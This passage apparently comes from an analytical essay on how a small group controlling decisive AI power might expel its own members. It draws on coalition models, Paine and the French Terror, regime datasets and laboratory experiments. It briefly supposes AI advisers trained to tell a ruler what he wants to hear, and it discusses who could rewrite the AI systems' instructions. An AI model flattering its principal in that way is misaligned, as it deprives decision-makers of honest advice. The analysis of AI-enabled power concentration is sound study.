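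The outcome also depends on who gets the victim's power. In Egorov and Sonin's version of the model, the survivors divide it in proportion to what they already have, so the stronger partner stays stronger. With AI systems, it might go to whoever gets the passwords first. If Ana expected to take over all of Carl's systems, she would have 8 to Ben's 4 and might join the plot after all. Ben would refuse if he foresaw this, but if both thought they could get the passwords first, both might take the risk.

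**Foresight.** Insiders with advanced AI advisers should easily work out who would be expelled next. But for the group to be stable, each must also believe that the others have worked it out. If Ana naively trusts Ben, he can use her help to expel Carl and then expel her. Once Carl notices how trusting she is, he has a reason to recruit her against Ben first, so her naivety puts all three in danger.

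**No binding promises.** The assumption that members cannot make binding promises protects the trio. If AI made such promises possible, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests it might, Ana and Ben could guarantee each other's places and safely expel Carl. All three could instead sign a guarantee that covered everyone, but Ana and Ben would each get more from the narrower agreement. Ana would get 43 per cent of the wealth instead of 25, and Ben would get 57 instead of 33. Members who wanted a general guarantee would therefore have to secure it before any smaller group could make its own.

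The hardest assumption to defend is that no member is stronger than all the rest combined. If the AI systems obey only the chair, the chair has nearly all the power and doesn't need allies to remove anyone. The others may foresee their removal, but they can't prevent it by refusing to help. The model also assumes that members' powers add up, which would be wrong if the systems required several people's approval, since each approver would then have a veto.

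The model also makes expulsion too easy. A subgroup with 51 per cent of the power always beats one with 49 per cent and loses almost nothing in the fight. Two nearly equal factions with autonomous weapons could do each other enormous damage, so a narrow majority might leave the minority alone even if it would be safe after winning.

### Whether exclusion turns inward

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a ruling group keeps shrinking as long as some subgroup can expel the rest and be safe afterwards. It stops shrinking when every workable plot needs help from someone who would be expelled next. The fear of being next can therefore hold a group together, even if its members dislike one another and would break any promise they made.

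This result doesn't depend on how the group treats outsiders or on the group's past. Ana, Ben and Carl are just as safe if they expelled Dana last week as if they founded the regime together. So the model doesn't support the idea that exclusion becomes a habit. It assumes that people who lose their places also lose their votes, and the results can change if they keep their votes.

Past violence does matter in another model that Egorov and Sonin describe. A ruler and a challenger fight for power, and the winner decides whether to execute the loser. A loser who survives becomes the next challenger, while an execution gives the winner one period without a challenge. Before deciding, the winner considers how many people the loser killed while in office.

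Two patterns can persist in this model. In the peaceful one, winners spare losers, and the same two rivals take turns in power for the rest of their lives. In the violent one, every winner kills the loser. A ruler who has already executed one opponent has less reputation to lose by executing another. Whoever overthrows that ruler also has more reason to kill him, since he might return to power and execute them.

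This model comes closer to supporting the claim that a group that excludes outsiders will go on to exclude its own members, but the victims in it are rivals for the top position rather than ordinary outsiders. In the model, a group that shut out the public but spared its own defeated members would have no reason to start killing them. A group whose leaders had already killed colleagues would be in more danger, although Egorov and Sonin note that a run of lucky outcomes can return a violent regime to the peaceful pattern.

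## The argument that rights for outsiders protect insiders

In most of the models so far, a member who loses her place loses everything. That is an assumption about how the regime treats outsiders, and its members could choose to treat them better. One argument for doing so appeals only to the members' self-interest:

1. Any insider may one day become an outsider.
2. Expulsion ends any protection that belongs only to insiders.
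3. A protection that belongs to everyone continues after expulsion.
4. A prudent insider should therefore want strong rights for outsiders, even if she cares nothing about them.

How much should she give up for this? Suppose a seat in the group is worth 100 to her, life as an outsider with rights is worth 40, and life as an outsider without rights is worth nothing. Let q be her chance of expulsion, and let x be what outsiders' rights cost her while she keeps her seat. The rights are worth having if

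40q > (1 − q)x.

A member with a 50 per cent chance of expulsion should accept a loss of up to 40. The limit falls to about 4.4 at 10 per cent and 0.8 at 2 per cent. So the argument may persuade a group's weakest member but not its strongest.

The members could instead promise to protect only each other, including anyone they later expel, and give nothing to the rest of the population. The argument for broad rights is incomplete without a reason to think this narrower promise would fail.

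### Paine's reasons

Thomas Paine made this argument in *Dissertation on First-Principles of Government* (1795), a pamphlet opposing the restriction of the vote to people with property. He had been a member of the National Convention, France's revolutionary assembly, until it expelled him as a foreigner, and he then spent ten months in prison. He wrote that people who want to exclude others think they have something to gain and nothing to lose, because equal rights already include them. He added that thousands of people had made this mistake and "sought more till they lost all".

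One of Paine's reasons is that anyone who wants to keep his own liberty "must guard even his enemy from oppression", or he sets a precedent that will eventually reach him too. Another is that once a constitution departs from equal rights, no principle settles where to draw the line. The same problem affects a promise that protects only members, because colleagues who can expel a member can also declare her a traitor whom the promise never covered. Paine complained that in revolutionary France, what counted as patriotism one day became treason the next.

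He also warned that a government can take away people's votes but not their right to rebel, and that the majority can overturn the government whenever they please. Rebellion would be no threat to a group with decisive AI power. The other two reasons don't depend on outsiders being strong, but they are less certain as predictions, since a precedent matters only if somebody later finds it useful.

Paine himself allowed one exception, which was that people who proposed taking the vote from others could justly lose their own for a time. A majority that wanted to purge its colleagues could accuse them of making such a proposal.

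### The Law of 22 Prairial

France had provided an example the year before. In June 1794 the country was at war, and the Convention governed largely through its Committee of Public Safety, which included Maximilien Robespierre. On 10 June, or 22 Prairial in the revolutionary calendar, his ally Georges Couthon introduced a law to speed up political trials. It denied defendants a lawyer, let juries convict without hearing witnesses, and made death the only penalty. Over the next seven weeks the Revolutionary Tribunal in Paris sent almost 1,400 people to the guillotine, more than in the previous fourteen months.

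The deputies worried mainly about themselves, because the law seemed to let the governing committees send a deputy for trial without asking the Convention. The next day the Convention tried to protect its members alone by declaring that only it could indict them, but Couthon and Robespierre made it withdraw the declaration a day later.

On 26 July Robespierre told the Convention that some of its members were conspirators but refused to name them. The deputies ordered his arrest the following day, and on 28 July he and Couthon were guillotined.

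Fear probably explains much of the timing. Because Robespierre gave no names, deputies with little else in common could all suspect they were on his list. But they had been in danger well before the new law. The tribunal had condemned 21 members of the Girondin faction in October 1793. In April 1794 it condemned Georges Danton, who had pushed for its creation. The Convention did not turn against Robespierre either time.

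By July, a French victory at Fleurus in late June had also weakened the case for emergency rule, and the two main governing committees were quarrelling. The city government called out the National Guard to support Robespierre, but most districts sent it no troops, and many of the men who did come drifted away during the night. Fear gave the deputies a motive, but they might well have lost if more guardsmen had supported Robespierre.

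The case gives some support to the claim that methods used to exclude outsiders are later used against members. The Convention had declared Robespierre and his allies outlaws, so the tribunal only had to confirm their identities before sending them to be executed. The Convention had introduced this procedure in March 1793 for rebels in the provinces and used it on its own members sixteen months later. Still, this is one case, and people remember it partly because it fits the argument so well.

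### When expelled members keep their votes

Formal models can test the argument without relying on a famous example. In the basic model of expulsion, Ana, Ben and Carl have powers of 3, 4 and 5. All three keep their places, because if any two expelled the third, the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. In a version that Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin published in 2009, people who lose their places in government keep their votes, so Ana and Ben can govern without Carl.

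Ben no longer threatens Ana once Carl is out of the ruling group. Ben would need more than six of the twelve votes to remove her, and he has four. Carl would gain nothing if Ben ruled alone, so he would help Ana block her removal. Ben could offer Carl Ana's place, but Ben's share of the wealth would then fall from 57 to 44 per cent.

| Member | Share if expelled members lose their votes | Share if they keep them |
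|---|---|---|
| Ana (3) | 25% | 43% |
| Ben (4) | 33% | 57% |
| Carl (5) | 42% | 0% |

The result supports part of the argument, because an outsider's right protects the weakest remaining insider. But the same right makes the first expulsion safe for those who carry it out. Carl would have kept his place if expelled members also lost their votes. If he foresaw this, he would oppose letting them vote, and as the strongest member he might be able to prevent it. He would find broad rights more attractive if they guaranteed outsiders a decent income as well as a vote.

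### Why a ruler might want limits

A strong member may still accept limits on his power if nobody will help him otherwise. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models a leader who needs captains to win power and to fight off later challengers. Once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money he promised them.

In Myerson's numerical example, the state yields 90 a year and a challenger appears about once every five years. The leader and his rivals each have 30 captains, who will fight for 2.5 a year apiece, or 75 in total. If the leader pays his captains, his position in peacetime is worth 100 to him in the long run. If he pays nobody and keeps all 90 until the next challenger defeats him, it is worth 360. The captains can work out that he would gain by not paying them, so they won't fight for him.

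The leader can solve this problem by creating a court, a forum where the captains meet, learn how he has treated each of them, and can depose him at once if he cheats anyone. He then gains nothing by cheating, so the captains can believe his promise. In this example, a court isn't enough if the captains can only refuse to fight in the next battle, because the leader would have years to enjoy the money first.

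The model supports rights for insiders better than it supports rights for everyone. Myerson points out that the leader might cheat people whom the court considers alien without losing the court's trust. Whom the court considers alien depends partly on custom and can change. English common law began around 1160 because Henry II needed to assure former supporters of both sides in a civil war that they would be treated equally, and later rulers extended its protections to more people. But Myerson also notes that military competition often drove the spread of political rights, because states needed large forces to be loyal in wartime. A state that fought with machines would have less reason to extend those rights.

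Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, agree that councils and legislatures can make a promise to share power believable, but they put more weight on the balance of force. In their model, only the ruler knows how much there is to share. When he says there is little, his allies can't tell whether he is lying, so they have to consider rebelling. A council that sees the accounts removes this suspicion and prevents needless rebellions.

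The council works only while the allies could really overthrow him. Let k be the share of all power that a coalition needs in order to govern, and r the ruler's own share. If he recruits no more allies than he needs, the fraction of them who must defect to bring him down is

(2k − 1)/(k − r).

If k is 60 per cent and the ruler holds 10 per cent of all power, 40 per cent of his allies must defect. That share rises to two-thirds if he holds 30 per cent, and to all of them if he holds 40 per cent. Above 40 per cent, nobody can govern without him, and at 60 per cent he no longer needs allies.

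In a 2009 working version of the study, Boix and Svolik compared dictatorships with and without legislatures in the second half of the twentieth century. Controlling for factors such as income and economic growth, they found that the risk of a coup was about one-eighth as high in dictatorships with a legislature. This may overstate the effect of legislatures because, in Boix and Svolik's own theory, legislatures survive mainly where power is already fairly balanced, and that balance might itself deter coups.

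Their data also suggest that a dictator is less likely to create a legislature when his income comes from one source. A dictator without a legislature had about a one in eight chance of creating one in a given year if the economy was highly diversified, but about one in 28 if it exported a single product. Oil exports on their own showed no significant effect, so the evidence is mixed. If the pattern is real, a ruler who drew nearly all his income from one set of AI systems would be unlikely to create a council that could restrain him.

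### Courts as insurance

Political scientists have studied a similar argument about independent courts. A government that might lose the next election may accept judges who limit it now, because the same judges will limit its successors. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), Tom Ginsburg compared constitutional courts in Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. He argued that politicians drafting a constitution have more reason to create a strong court if they are unsure of winning power under it.

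Matthew Stephenson set out a formal version of this argument in *When the Devil Turns* (2003). In his model, rival parties obey the courts if they expect to alternate in power, care enough about the future and dislike risk, and if the judges are moderate. His test on data from many countries supported the link between political competition and obedience to the courts, but it compared countries with one another rather than following each over time.

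These studies explain why rulers might want the insurance. *The Provision of Insurance?* (Epperly 2013) tests whether it works, using leaders who left office between 1960 and 2004. Leaders in countries with more independent courts were significantly more likely to go unpunished. This is the most direct evidence for the argument's third step, although those leaders may also have gone unpunished because their countries' politics were gentler or because they had done less wrong.

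Independent courts don't protect everyone who loses power. A South Korean court sentenced former president Yoon to life in prison after his attempt at martial law. Members of a group that had seized power illegally might fear the same punishment, and outsiders with votes could elect a government that wanted revenge. Rights to a lawyer and a fair trial would still help a guilty insider, but she might reasonably prefer an amnesty.

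Demand for insurance also depends on how likely the loss seems. Davis, in *The "Case" for Independent Courts* (2024), estimates autocrats' risk of losing office and argues that those at higher risk are more likely to tolerate or create independent courts. Epperly and Zeng (*Replication Data for The Demand for Insurance*, 2024) also consider how severe the loss would be. Members of an AI-backed group would need insurance if their colleagues could remove them, especially if an expelled member had nowhere to flee and no prospect of a later regime restoring her. They might underestimate this need because no outsider could overthrow them.

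Stephenson's mechanism would also be weaker in such a group. A party that respects the courts today can hope that its rivals will do the same later, but once members permanently expel a colleague, she can never reward them for treating her well or punish them for treating her badly.

### Who would enforce the rights?

A ruler who wants to violate people's rights currently needs officials, police or soldiers to do it, as Dragu and Polborn (2013) point out. Obedient machines would remove this check, because the ruler would no longer need people who can refuse.

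Elites may still have reasons to keep some institutions that involve outsiders. In the model of *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Trebbi, 2015), ruling elites share power better through elections than through the alternatives, even if citizens pose no threat of rebellion and nobody can make binding promises. An AI-backed group might therefore let the public vote on which of its members should lead. But this would protect outsiders only narrowly, since they could have this vote and no other rights. It would be of little use if the winner could take sole control of the AI before the next election.

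AI systems might enforce rights if their developers trained them to follow the law. A robot police force that refused to arrest an expelled member without a court order would be resisting orders as some of the soldiers in Seoul did, perhaps more reliably. It would also protect people who had no force of their own, which arrangements that rely on the threat of rebellion cannot do.

Following the law would not be enough, however. The Convention passed the Law of 22 Prairial, so AI systems that followed whatever law was in force would have carried it out. The systems would have to uphold certain rights even when a new law violated them, and the judges who interpreted those rights would have to be independent of the members who wanted to get rid of a colleague.

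The protection would also depend on who could change the systems' instructions. If the chair could do so alone, everyone else's rights would last only as long as the chair wished. If a majority of the nine could, a majority planning a purge could rewrite the instructions first. Requiring all nine to agree would give each member a veto, but this would protect her only if expelling her did not remove it. Giving a veto to an independent body of outsiders would avoid that problem, but the group would no longer fully control the systems. Its strongest member would probably resist this most, and could most easily prevent it once the systems obeyed him.

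## What data on past regimes show about coalition size, purges and coups

Political scientists have compiled records of thousands of leaders and regimes, which help show how often members of a ruling group have removed one another. Models can show when members would have reason to do this, but not how often it has happened. Most of the records follow leaders or whole regimes and contain much less about what happened to the other members of the group.

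### Who removes autocrats

Dorsch and Maarek (2015), in *Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies*, use Archigos, a dataset of national leaders, to count how autocrats lost power between 1875 and 2004. Leaving aside foreign interventions, 75 per cent of irregular (forced) removals were coups in which the elite replaced one autocrat with another. The figure leaves out autocrats who died naturally or gave up power voluntarily, so the share of all autocrats who fell to coups is lower.

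Insiders also ended many regimes. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes from 1789 to 2016. They ended most commonly through coups and regime changes that the incumbents guided. Outsiders often gained little when an autocratic regime fell. Dorsch and Maarek cite a figure that 72 per cent of authoritarian breakdowns between 1950 and 2006 brought no improvement in political institutions.

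Yet outsiders can help cause coups. In Dorsch and Maarek's model, members of the elite replace an unpopular ruler to calm the public before protests become a revolution. Consistent with this, their data from sub-Saharan Africa show that coups were more likely when unrest was more intense. A statistical method designed to separate the effect of unrest from other causes supported the same conclusion. In Burkina Faso, for example, the military removed President Blaise Compaoré in 2014 after massive protests. Koehler and Albrecht, in *Revolutions and the Military*, call such interventions "endgame coups" and find that military leaders use them to preserve the authoritarian system.

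If AI could suppress protest, the elite would have less need to sacrifice an unpopular ruler. Some coups of the kind counted in the 75 per cent figure might then not happen, although nobody knows how many. That would make the ruler safer, but it would not protect colleagues he wanted to remove.

### Why broad coalitions last longer

*Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarises a 2025 study of the social groups that kept regimes in power between 1789 and 2020. A group counts as a supporter only if the regime would be substantially more likely to fall without it. Examples include military officers, landowners and the urban middle class.

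An otherwise average regime with one supporting group had about a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in the following year. With ten or more groups, the chance was below 4 per cent. If those rates stayed constant, the regime with one group would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years, and the regime with ten or more would have at least a 66 per cent chance. This comparison holds the number of supporters constant, so it measures the effect of diversity rather than size.

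Size had a similar effect when diversity was held constant. Larger coalitions reduced the risk of breakdown through popular uprisings, but they did not seem to reduce the risk from military coups or from self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally takes more power.

Kiflemariam and Knutsen nevertheless list greater exposure to coups among the dangers of a narrow coalition, reasoning that a regime with few supporters can collapse when one of them defects. This is plausible, but their estimates for coalition size don't show it. Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) similarly say in *Behind the Throne* that diverse coalitions help especially against revolutions and civil wars. The evidence that large or diverse coalitions protect a regime from outsiders is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they protect it from insiders.

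The estimate doesn't prove that coalition size has no effect on coups, because it measures only whether the risk steadily rises or falls as coalitions grow. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that coup risk peaked a little below the middle of their scale, and a rise followed by a fall could produce an estimate near zero.

A group with decisive AI power could defeat any uprising, so most of the measured benefit of a large coalition might disappear.

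The 10 per cent figure is also a poor guide to how fragile a small group controlling advanced AI would be. It describes regimes with one essential social group, which might contain many thousands of people. A few rulers with obedient AI systems might not need the support of any social group.

### What the coalition data can and cannot show

Some of the link between broad support and survival may run the other way, because people have more reason to support a regime that looks likely to last. Economic development and the degree of democracy could also affect both, but the researchers controlled for them, and the results held when they compared only autocracies. Other differences between countries could still affect the results, such as how well the state worked before the regime took over.

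The data also depend on judgement. About 1,000 country experts identified each regime's supporters from a list of 14 social groups and rated the size of the coalition on a five-point scale. Before doing so, they saw when and how each regime had ended. This was meant to ensure that everyone rated the same regime, but an expert who knows that a popular revolt brought down a government may be more inclined to remember its support as narrow.

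Knutsen and colleagues compared their ratings of coalition size with another dataset's estimates of the share of the population behind the leader. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.56 across the four years they checked, about what they expected from two related but different measures. Experts disagreed more about very small and very large coalitions than about mid-sized ones, so the ratings are less certain for the regimes most like a small ruling group.

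A regime's survival is also a poor measure of its members' safety. If a ruler shot all his generals and promised their jobs to loyal colonels, military officers might still support the regime. It could then survive with the same number of supporting groups.

### Why juntas are short-lived

Military regimes, in which a group of officers can restrain the leader, seem to offer strong evidence that narrow rule is fragile. They control the soldiers and weapons, yet they do not last as long as other kinds of autocracy. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) reports that their leaders also lose office more often, usually to other officers.

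However, many military regimes give up power voluntarily. Officers often care more about keeping the army united than about governing, so when they disagree badly they may hold an election and return to military duties. About 43 per cent of the military regimes that fell between 1946 and 2010 ended by force, compared with 64 per cent of regimes run by a dominant party and more than 90 per cent of personalist dictatorships, in which one leader holds power personally. About 62 per cent of military regimes gave way to democracy, compared with 36 per cent of personalist ones.

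Members of a junta can give up power and return to the barracks, but members of an AI-backed group might have no safe way to step down, since they could face punishment. Kailitz and Stockemer (2017), in *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types*, argue that autocracies are durable when the elite's fate is tied to the regime's, as it is for a ruling nobility. On this view, an AI-backed group could last much longer than a junta, even though its members would have the same reasons to distrust one another.

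### How collective leadership becomes personal rule

Juntas tend to be led collectively immediately after they seize power. Geddes and colleagues explain that the leader needs the other officers because anyone with a few hundred troops might be able to overthrow him. He can reassure them by retiring from active duty, which limits his control over their careers, or by letting them run ministries and the security services. In return, they promise not to overthrow him.

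This bargain works best in a disciplined army, where senior officers can guarantee how their subordinates will behave. If ethnic or personal rivalries divide the army, senior officers can't make that guarantee, so the leader has reason to build a civilian party as a counterweight. He can also play the factions off against each other until the other officers have no real power.

AI could strengthen or weaken this bargain. If each member's machines reliably obeyed him, he could promise that his forces would not attack the leader, and the leader would have less reason to seek a counterweight. Suspicion that the machines had secret loyalties would have the opposite effect, because no member could then vouch for his own.

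Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, trace the steps towards personal rule using data that Geddes, Wright and Frantz collected on 466 dictators. The data cover eight signs of personal power, four in the party and government and four in the armed forces. In the party and government, the most common first step by far was to make holding office depend on loyalty to the dictator. Of the dictators who took this step first, 83 per cent did so in their first year.

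The table gives the six most common ways of starting to take control of the armed forces.

| First step | Dictators | Average years in power |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal appointments | 139 | 9.3 |
| Loyal appointments and control of the security services | 46 | 12.5 |
| Loyal appointments and purges | 43 | 8.9 |
| Control of the security services | 42 | 11.5 |
| A new paramilitary force | 10 | 12.5 |
| Purges alone | 7 | 3.7 |

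Escribà-Folch and Timoneda conclude that dictators usually install loyalists first and purge only later. Twenty-nine dictators purged as a separate step, on average about six years after installing loyalists. Kim Il Sung moved faster, appointing loyalists soon after he took power in North Korea in 1948 and carrying out a large purge two years later.

The early years may be less safe for insiders than this order suggests. Fifty of the dictators in the table purged officers as all or part of their first step, compared with 29 who did so as their second. The dataset also counts a purge only when a leader imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial. Forced retirements count under loyal appointments, so an insider who loses her post in the first year might appear in the data only through someone else's appointment.

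The data also don't show that waiting before purging helps dictators stay in power longer. Of the 139 who began with loyal appointments alone, 20 purged next and stayed in power for 14 years on average. Another 96 took no second step and averaged less than six years. But the late purgers had to survive long enough to purge, so their average tenure would be longer even if purging didn't help them. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda caution that short tenures may explain why some leaders took few steps.

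For a group backed by AI, the equivalent of appointing a loyalist might be giving a trusted engineer permission to change the AI systems' instructions. This would look like ordinary administration, but it could matter more than promoting a dozen colonels.

### After a failed coup

Power can also become concentrated suddenly. About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed, and data on 114 countries from 1946 to 2010 suggest that dictators often respond to a failed coup by sharply increasing their personal power.

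In Libya, for example, Muammar Gaddafi and other young officers overthrew the monarchy in 1969 and set up a Revolutionary Command Council of 12 members. For several years his power seemed to be declining. He gave up the premiership in 1972 and his remaining administrative duties in 1974, although he kept command of the armed forces. In 1975 some council members and several army officers attempted a coup. When it failed, Gaddafi cut the council to five members, and in 1977 he abolished it.

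A failed coup gives a ruler a motive to act, because it proves that some insiders want him gone. It also gives him an opportunity. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda point out that the threat of another coup is temporarily less believable, so colleagues who might have stopped a power grab before the attempt no longer can. The ruler also learns who stayed loyal.

Cause and effect are hard to separate because a ruler who is already taking power from his colleagues may provoke the coup. To reduce this problem, researchers compared countries that had a failed coup with weighted combinations of similar countries that had not. This makes a causal effect more credible but cannot remove every hidden difference between the countries. Some political scientists have argued that rulers who survive a coup attempt may share more power to placate their opponents.

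These results make a pre-emptive coup riskier for everyone in the group, including members who took no part.

### A few partners or many

Adding members to a ruling group might make it easier for the leader to escape the group's control. Insiders can restrain a leader only if they have resources of their own and can act together. If they come from many backgrounds, they may distrust one another too much to do so. Like Ana in the expulsion model, the weaker factions may refuse to join a plot with stronger partners and side with the leader instead.

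A simple formula expresses the argument. Let P be the power that insiders hold and C their cohesion, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Their capacity to act against the leader is then

P + (P × C).

If P is 0.5 and C is 0.8, the elite's capacity is 0.9. If the leader then brings in several new factions, so that P rises to 0.6 but C falls to 0.2, their capacity drops to 0.72, even though he has given away more power. If P is zero, cohesion makes no difference, which may be why a united elite in North Korea has so little influence over its leader.

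Miguel de la Madrid, a former president of Mexico, recalled in his memoirs that his own power grew when the regime admitted new political forces, because the old guard realised that he had other options. His recollection is consistent with Geddes and colleagues' account of divided juntas and with Marcum and Brown's finding that the smallest coalitions had more coups.

Researchers have used this formula to score 204 autocracies from 1946 to 2017. Because the assumption that cohesion makes insiders stronger is built into the formula, the scores cannot confirm it. Support for it comes more from examples and from the general difficulty of organising people who want different things.

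If the argument is right, diversity could protect a regime from outsiders but leave its members more vulnerable to their leader. In the fictional council of nine, the chair might welcome generals, officials and company executives because they would find it hard to unite against him. Giving outsiders legal rights but no seats on the council would avoid this problem, since it would not divide the people who have to restrain him.

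### The economic cost of personal rule

Members who fear one-person rule could argue that it would make the whole group poorer. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025, revised January 2026) compares economic growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Average growth was 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in autocracies with strong parties or other institutions, and 1.37 per cent in personalist autocracies. An extra percentage point of growth each year for fifty years makes income 64 per cent higher than it would otherwise be.

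Blattman and colleagues then controlled for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes from year to year, and each country's recent income. They tried eight measures of autocracy and six of personal rule. Autocracies did significantly worse than democracies under five of the eight autocracy measures. Personalist regimes accounted for the gap wherever it appeared. These regimes had lower productivity, and the evidence also suggested some mix of low private investment, poor public services and conflict.

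The estimates show a causal effect only if, after accounting for a country's past income, nothing else that influences growth also shifts the country towards personal rule. Blattman and colleagues urge caution about such causal claims. Their definition of personalist rule includes rule by a "small elite", so an AI-backed council of nine might already count as personalist, the category with slower growth, before anyone took sole control.

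AI could weaken some of the causes. For example, a ruler whose machines did most of the work would have less need to attract private investors. He might still make terrible decisions if his advisers told him what he wanted to hear, as AI advisers trained to please him could.

Even the full penalty would only weakly deter an ambitious member. After fifty years of growing one percentage point more slowly, the economy would be about 39 per cent smaller. Its sole ruler would still control more than five times as much as someone with a one-ninth share of the larger economy.

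## Laboratory experiments on shrinking coalitions and expulsion

Records of past regimes show when leaders fell but rarely how insiders decided which colleague to drop. In a laboratory, researchers can change a single rule, such as how many supporters a leader needs, and watch what everyone does.

People in these experiments turn on one another either to punish someone who broke a rule or to take another member's share of the money. If punishment were the only motive, members who kept the rules would be fairly safe, but the desire for money endangers anyone the others can do without.

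### Leaders who pay a few supporters

In *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory*, Bausch (2015) had leaders play a game against other groups, divide the winnings within their own group and then stand for re-selection. Leaders could spend the winnings on a public good for the whole group or on private payments to particular citizens. Some leaders needed a large coalition to stay in place and others only a small one.

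As selectorate theory predicts, leaders with large coalitions relied heavily on public goods, while leaders with small coalitions more often paid particular citizens. People who had backed a small-coalition leader received more private payments in later rounds than people who hadn't, but backing a large-coalition leader brought no such reward. An earlier experiment, *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2014), found that autocratic leaders earned more than democratic ones, while their citizens earned less on average.

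Small-coalition leaders also earned more as the rounds went on. Bausch takes this as a sign that they narrowed their coalitions after consolidating power. That may be right, but a leader could also earn more by paying the same supporters less. In the model of Melnick and colleagues, supporters accept lower pay as they become more secure, so the leader's rising profits could mean that the remaining supporters were safer.

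### When partners can eliminate each other

Jandoc and Juarez (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, tested the expulsion model of Acemoglu and colleagues directly. At the University of Hawaii, 132 students played in groups of three, with powers of 20, 35 and 45, usually for a pot of $5. A randomly chosen player proposed a coalition, which needed more than half of the group's power to pass. A coalition that passed eliminated everyone outside it, and its members could then eliminate one another under the same rule. If every proposal failed, the remaining players divided the pot in proportion to their power.

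This is the situation of Ana, Ben and Carl with different numbers, so three players who look ahead should all stay.

At least half of the first few paid games ended with one player taking the whole pot. All three players survived in about 30 per cent of the earlier games and about 40 per cent of the later ones.

The weakest players often brought about their own removal by forming a pact with one stronger player. In the earlier games, 59 per cent of their proposals were for such a pact. When they formed one with the middle player, the middle player ended up with the whole pot 79 per cent of the time. As players gained experience, the share of these proposals fell to 24 per cent in later games.

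Stronger players took advantage of the mistake. The middle player's first proposal was a pact with the weakest player 73 per cent of the time, and the weakest accepted about two in five of these offers. Proposing the pact earned the middle player $2.84 on average, compared with $1.80 for proposing that all three stay. A refusal cost the middle player little, because the group usually stayed together afterwards.

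Jandoc and Juarez classify 44 per cent of the players as mostly following the model's strategy, 23 per cent as short-sighted and 33 per cent as exploiting other people's short-sightedness. So a minority of short-sighted players was enough to make betrayal profitable. Members of a ruling group would probably know more about politics than the students who played, but they might not survive long enough to learn from a mistake.

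### Partners who are too strong

In the same model, a member can lose her place by gaining power. *Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar idea with 240 participants at Wuhan University. In each group of four, three weak players had four votes each and the fourth, strong player had seven or nine. A coalition with a majority of the votes won a prize. The strong player needed only one partner to win, while the weak players could win without her only if all three united.

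When players voted on the coalition and the division of the prize together, having nine votes instead of seven did not significantly change the strong player's chance of joining the winning coalition. In other groups, the members of the winning coalition divided the prize after it formed, and a division needed more than two-thirds of their votes. In a coalition of two, a strong player with seven votes held 64 per cent of the votes and still needed her partner's consent, while one with nine held 69 per cent and could take the whole prize.

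In these groups, players with nine votes were in the winning coalition significantly less often than players with seven. Letting them promise a fair division beforehand didn't solve the problem. The weak players seem to have reasoned much as Ana does when she refuses to join Ben.

### Allies who fight over the prize

Sharing can break down even when both parties would gain from it. *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) describes an experiment with 282 people at the University of Munich. Two allies competed against a third player for 450 tokens, worth €10, and each side's chance of winning depended on how much it spent. If the allies won, each chose whether to split the prize or fight for all of it. If either chose to fight, a fight nearly always followed.

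Former allies spent an average of 165 tokens each on these fights. Each had an even chance of winning 450 tokens, so a fight was worth about 60 tokens to each of them, compared with 225 from an equal split.

Fights were more likely when the peaceful division was 70 to 30, although even the smaller share, 135 tokens, was worth more than the average outcome of a fight. They were also more likely, and more intense, when the allies had contributed unequally to their victory. Declaring peaceful intentions in advance didn't make peace more likely.

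When a later fight was more likely, the allies also put less effort into defeating the third player. Distrust among insiders could therefore help outsiders even before the insiders openly split. This matters most while a group is still trying to gain power. Once it had decisive AI power, it could probably defeat outsiders with little effort, unless its members had divided the machines into rival camps.

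### Expelling people who don't contribute

In other experiments, the threat of expulsion made people cooperate more. Participants played a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a fund that benefits everyone. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping her own money and still sharing in the fund.

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) had 128 Brown University students play in groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, players received 10 experimental dollars, which they could keep or contribute to a shared fund. Every dollar in the fund paid 20 cents to each member, so each player earned 32 dollars a round if everyone contributed everything and 10 if nobody contributed. In groups that could not expel members, average contributions fell from 67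 per cent of players' money in the first round to 8 per cent in the last.

In the version with expulsion, players saw one another's contributions and could vote people out after every round except the last. If at least half the group voted against someone, that person moved permanently to a second group, where players received half as much money. Everyone who had voted for the expulsion paid a small fee. In the four groups that had first played without expulsion, contributions began at 83 per cent and reached nearly 98 per cent by the twelfth round among players still in the original group.

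These groups expelled an average of 4.5 of their 16 members. Groups that played with expulsion from the start lost an average of 2.25 members in the first 15 rounds and 1.25 when they played again. Those expelled were always the lowest contributors, sometimes along with the next-lowest. Many low contributors first received a few votes as a warning, and most responded by giving more. Average earnings were higher than in the game without expulsion, even counting the expelled players.

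But the cooperation depended on the threat of expulsion. Contributions fell sharply in the final round, when no vote would follow. Cinyabuguma and colleagues argue that relying on the threat had kept players from developing trust in one another. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* extended their work by allowing expulsion only once, after the fifth of 15 rounds. Adding a vote on punishment after the tenth round raised contributions in the rounds before that vote.

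Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, made expulsion a greater loss to the group. In Bonn, 96 students played ten rounds in groups of six. Expelled players kept their basic income but took no further part, so the group permanently lost anything they might have contributed. The 16 groups expelled 33 people, about two per group. Contributions rose above 80 per cent among the remaining players, and averaged around 70 per cent even when expelled players are counted as contributing nothing.

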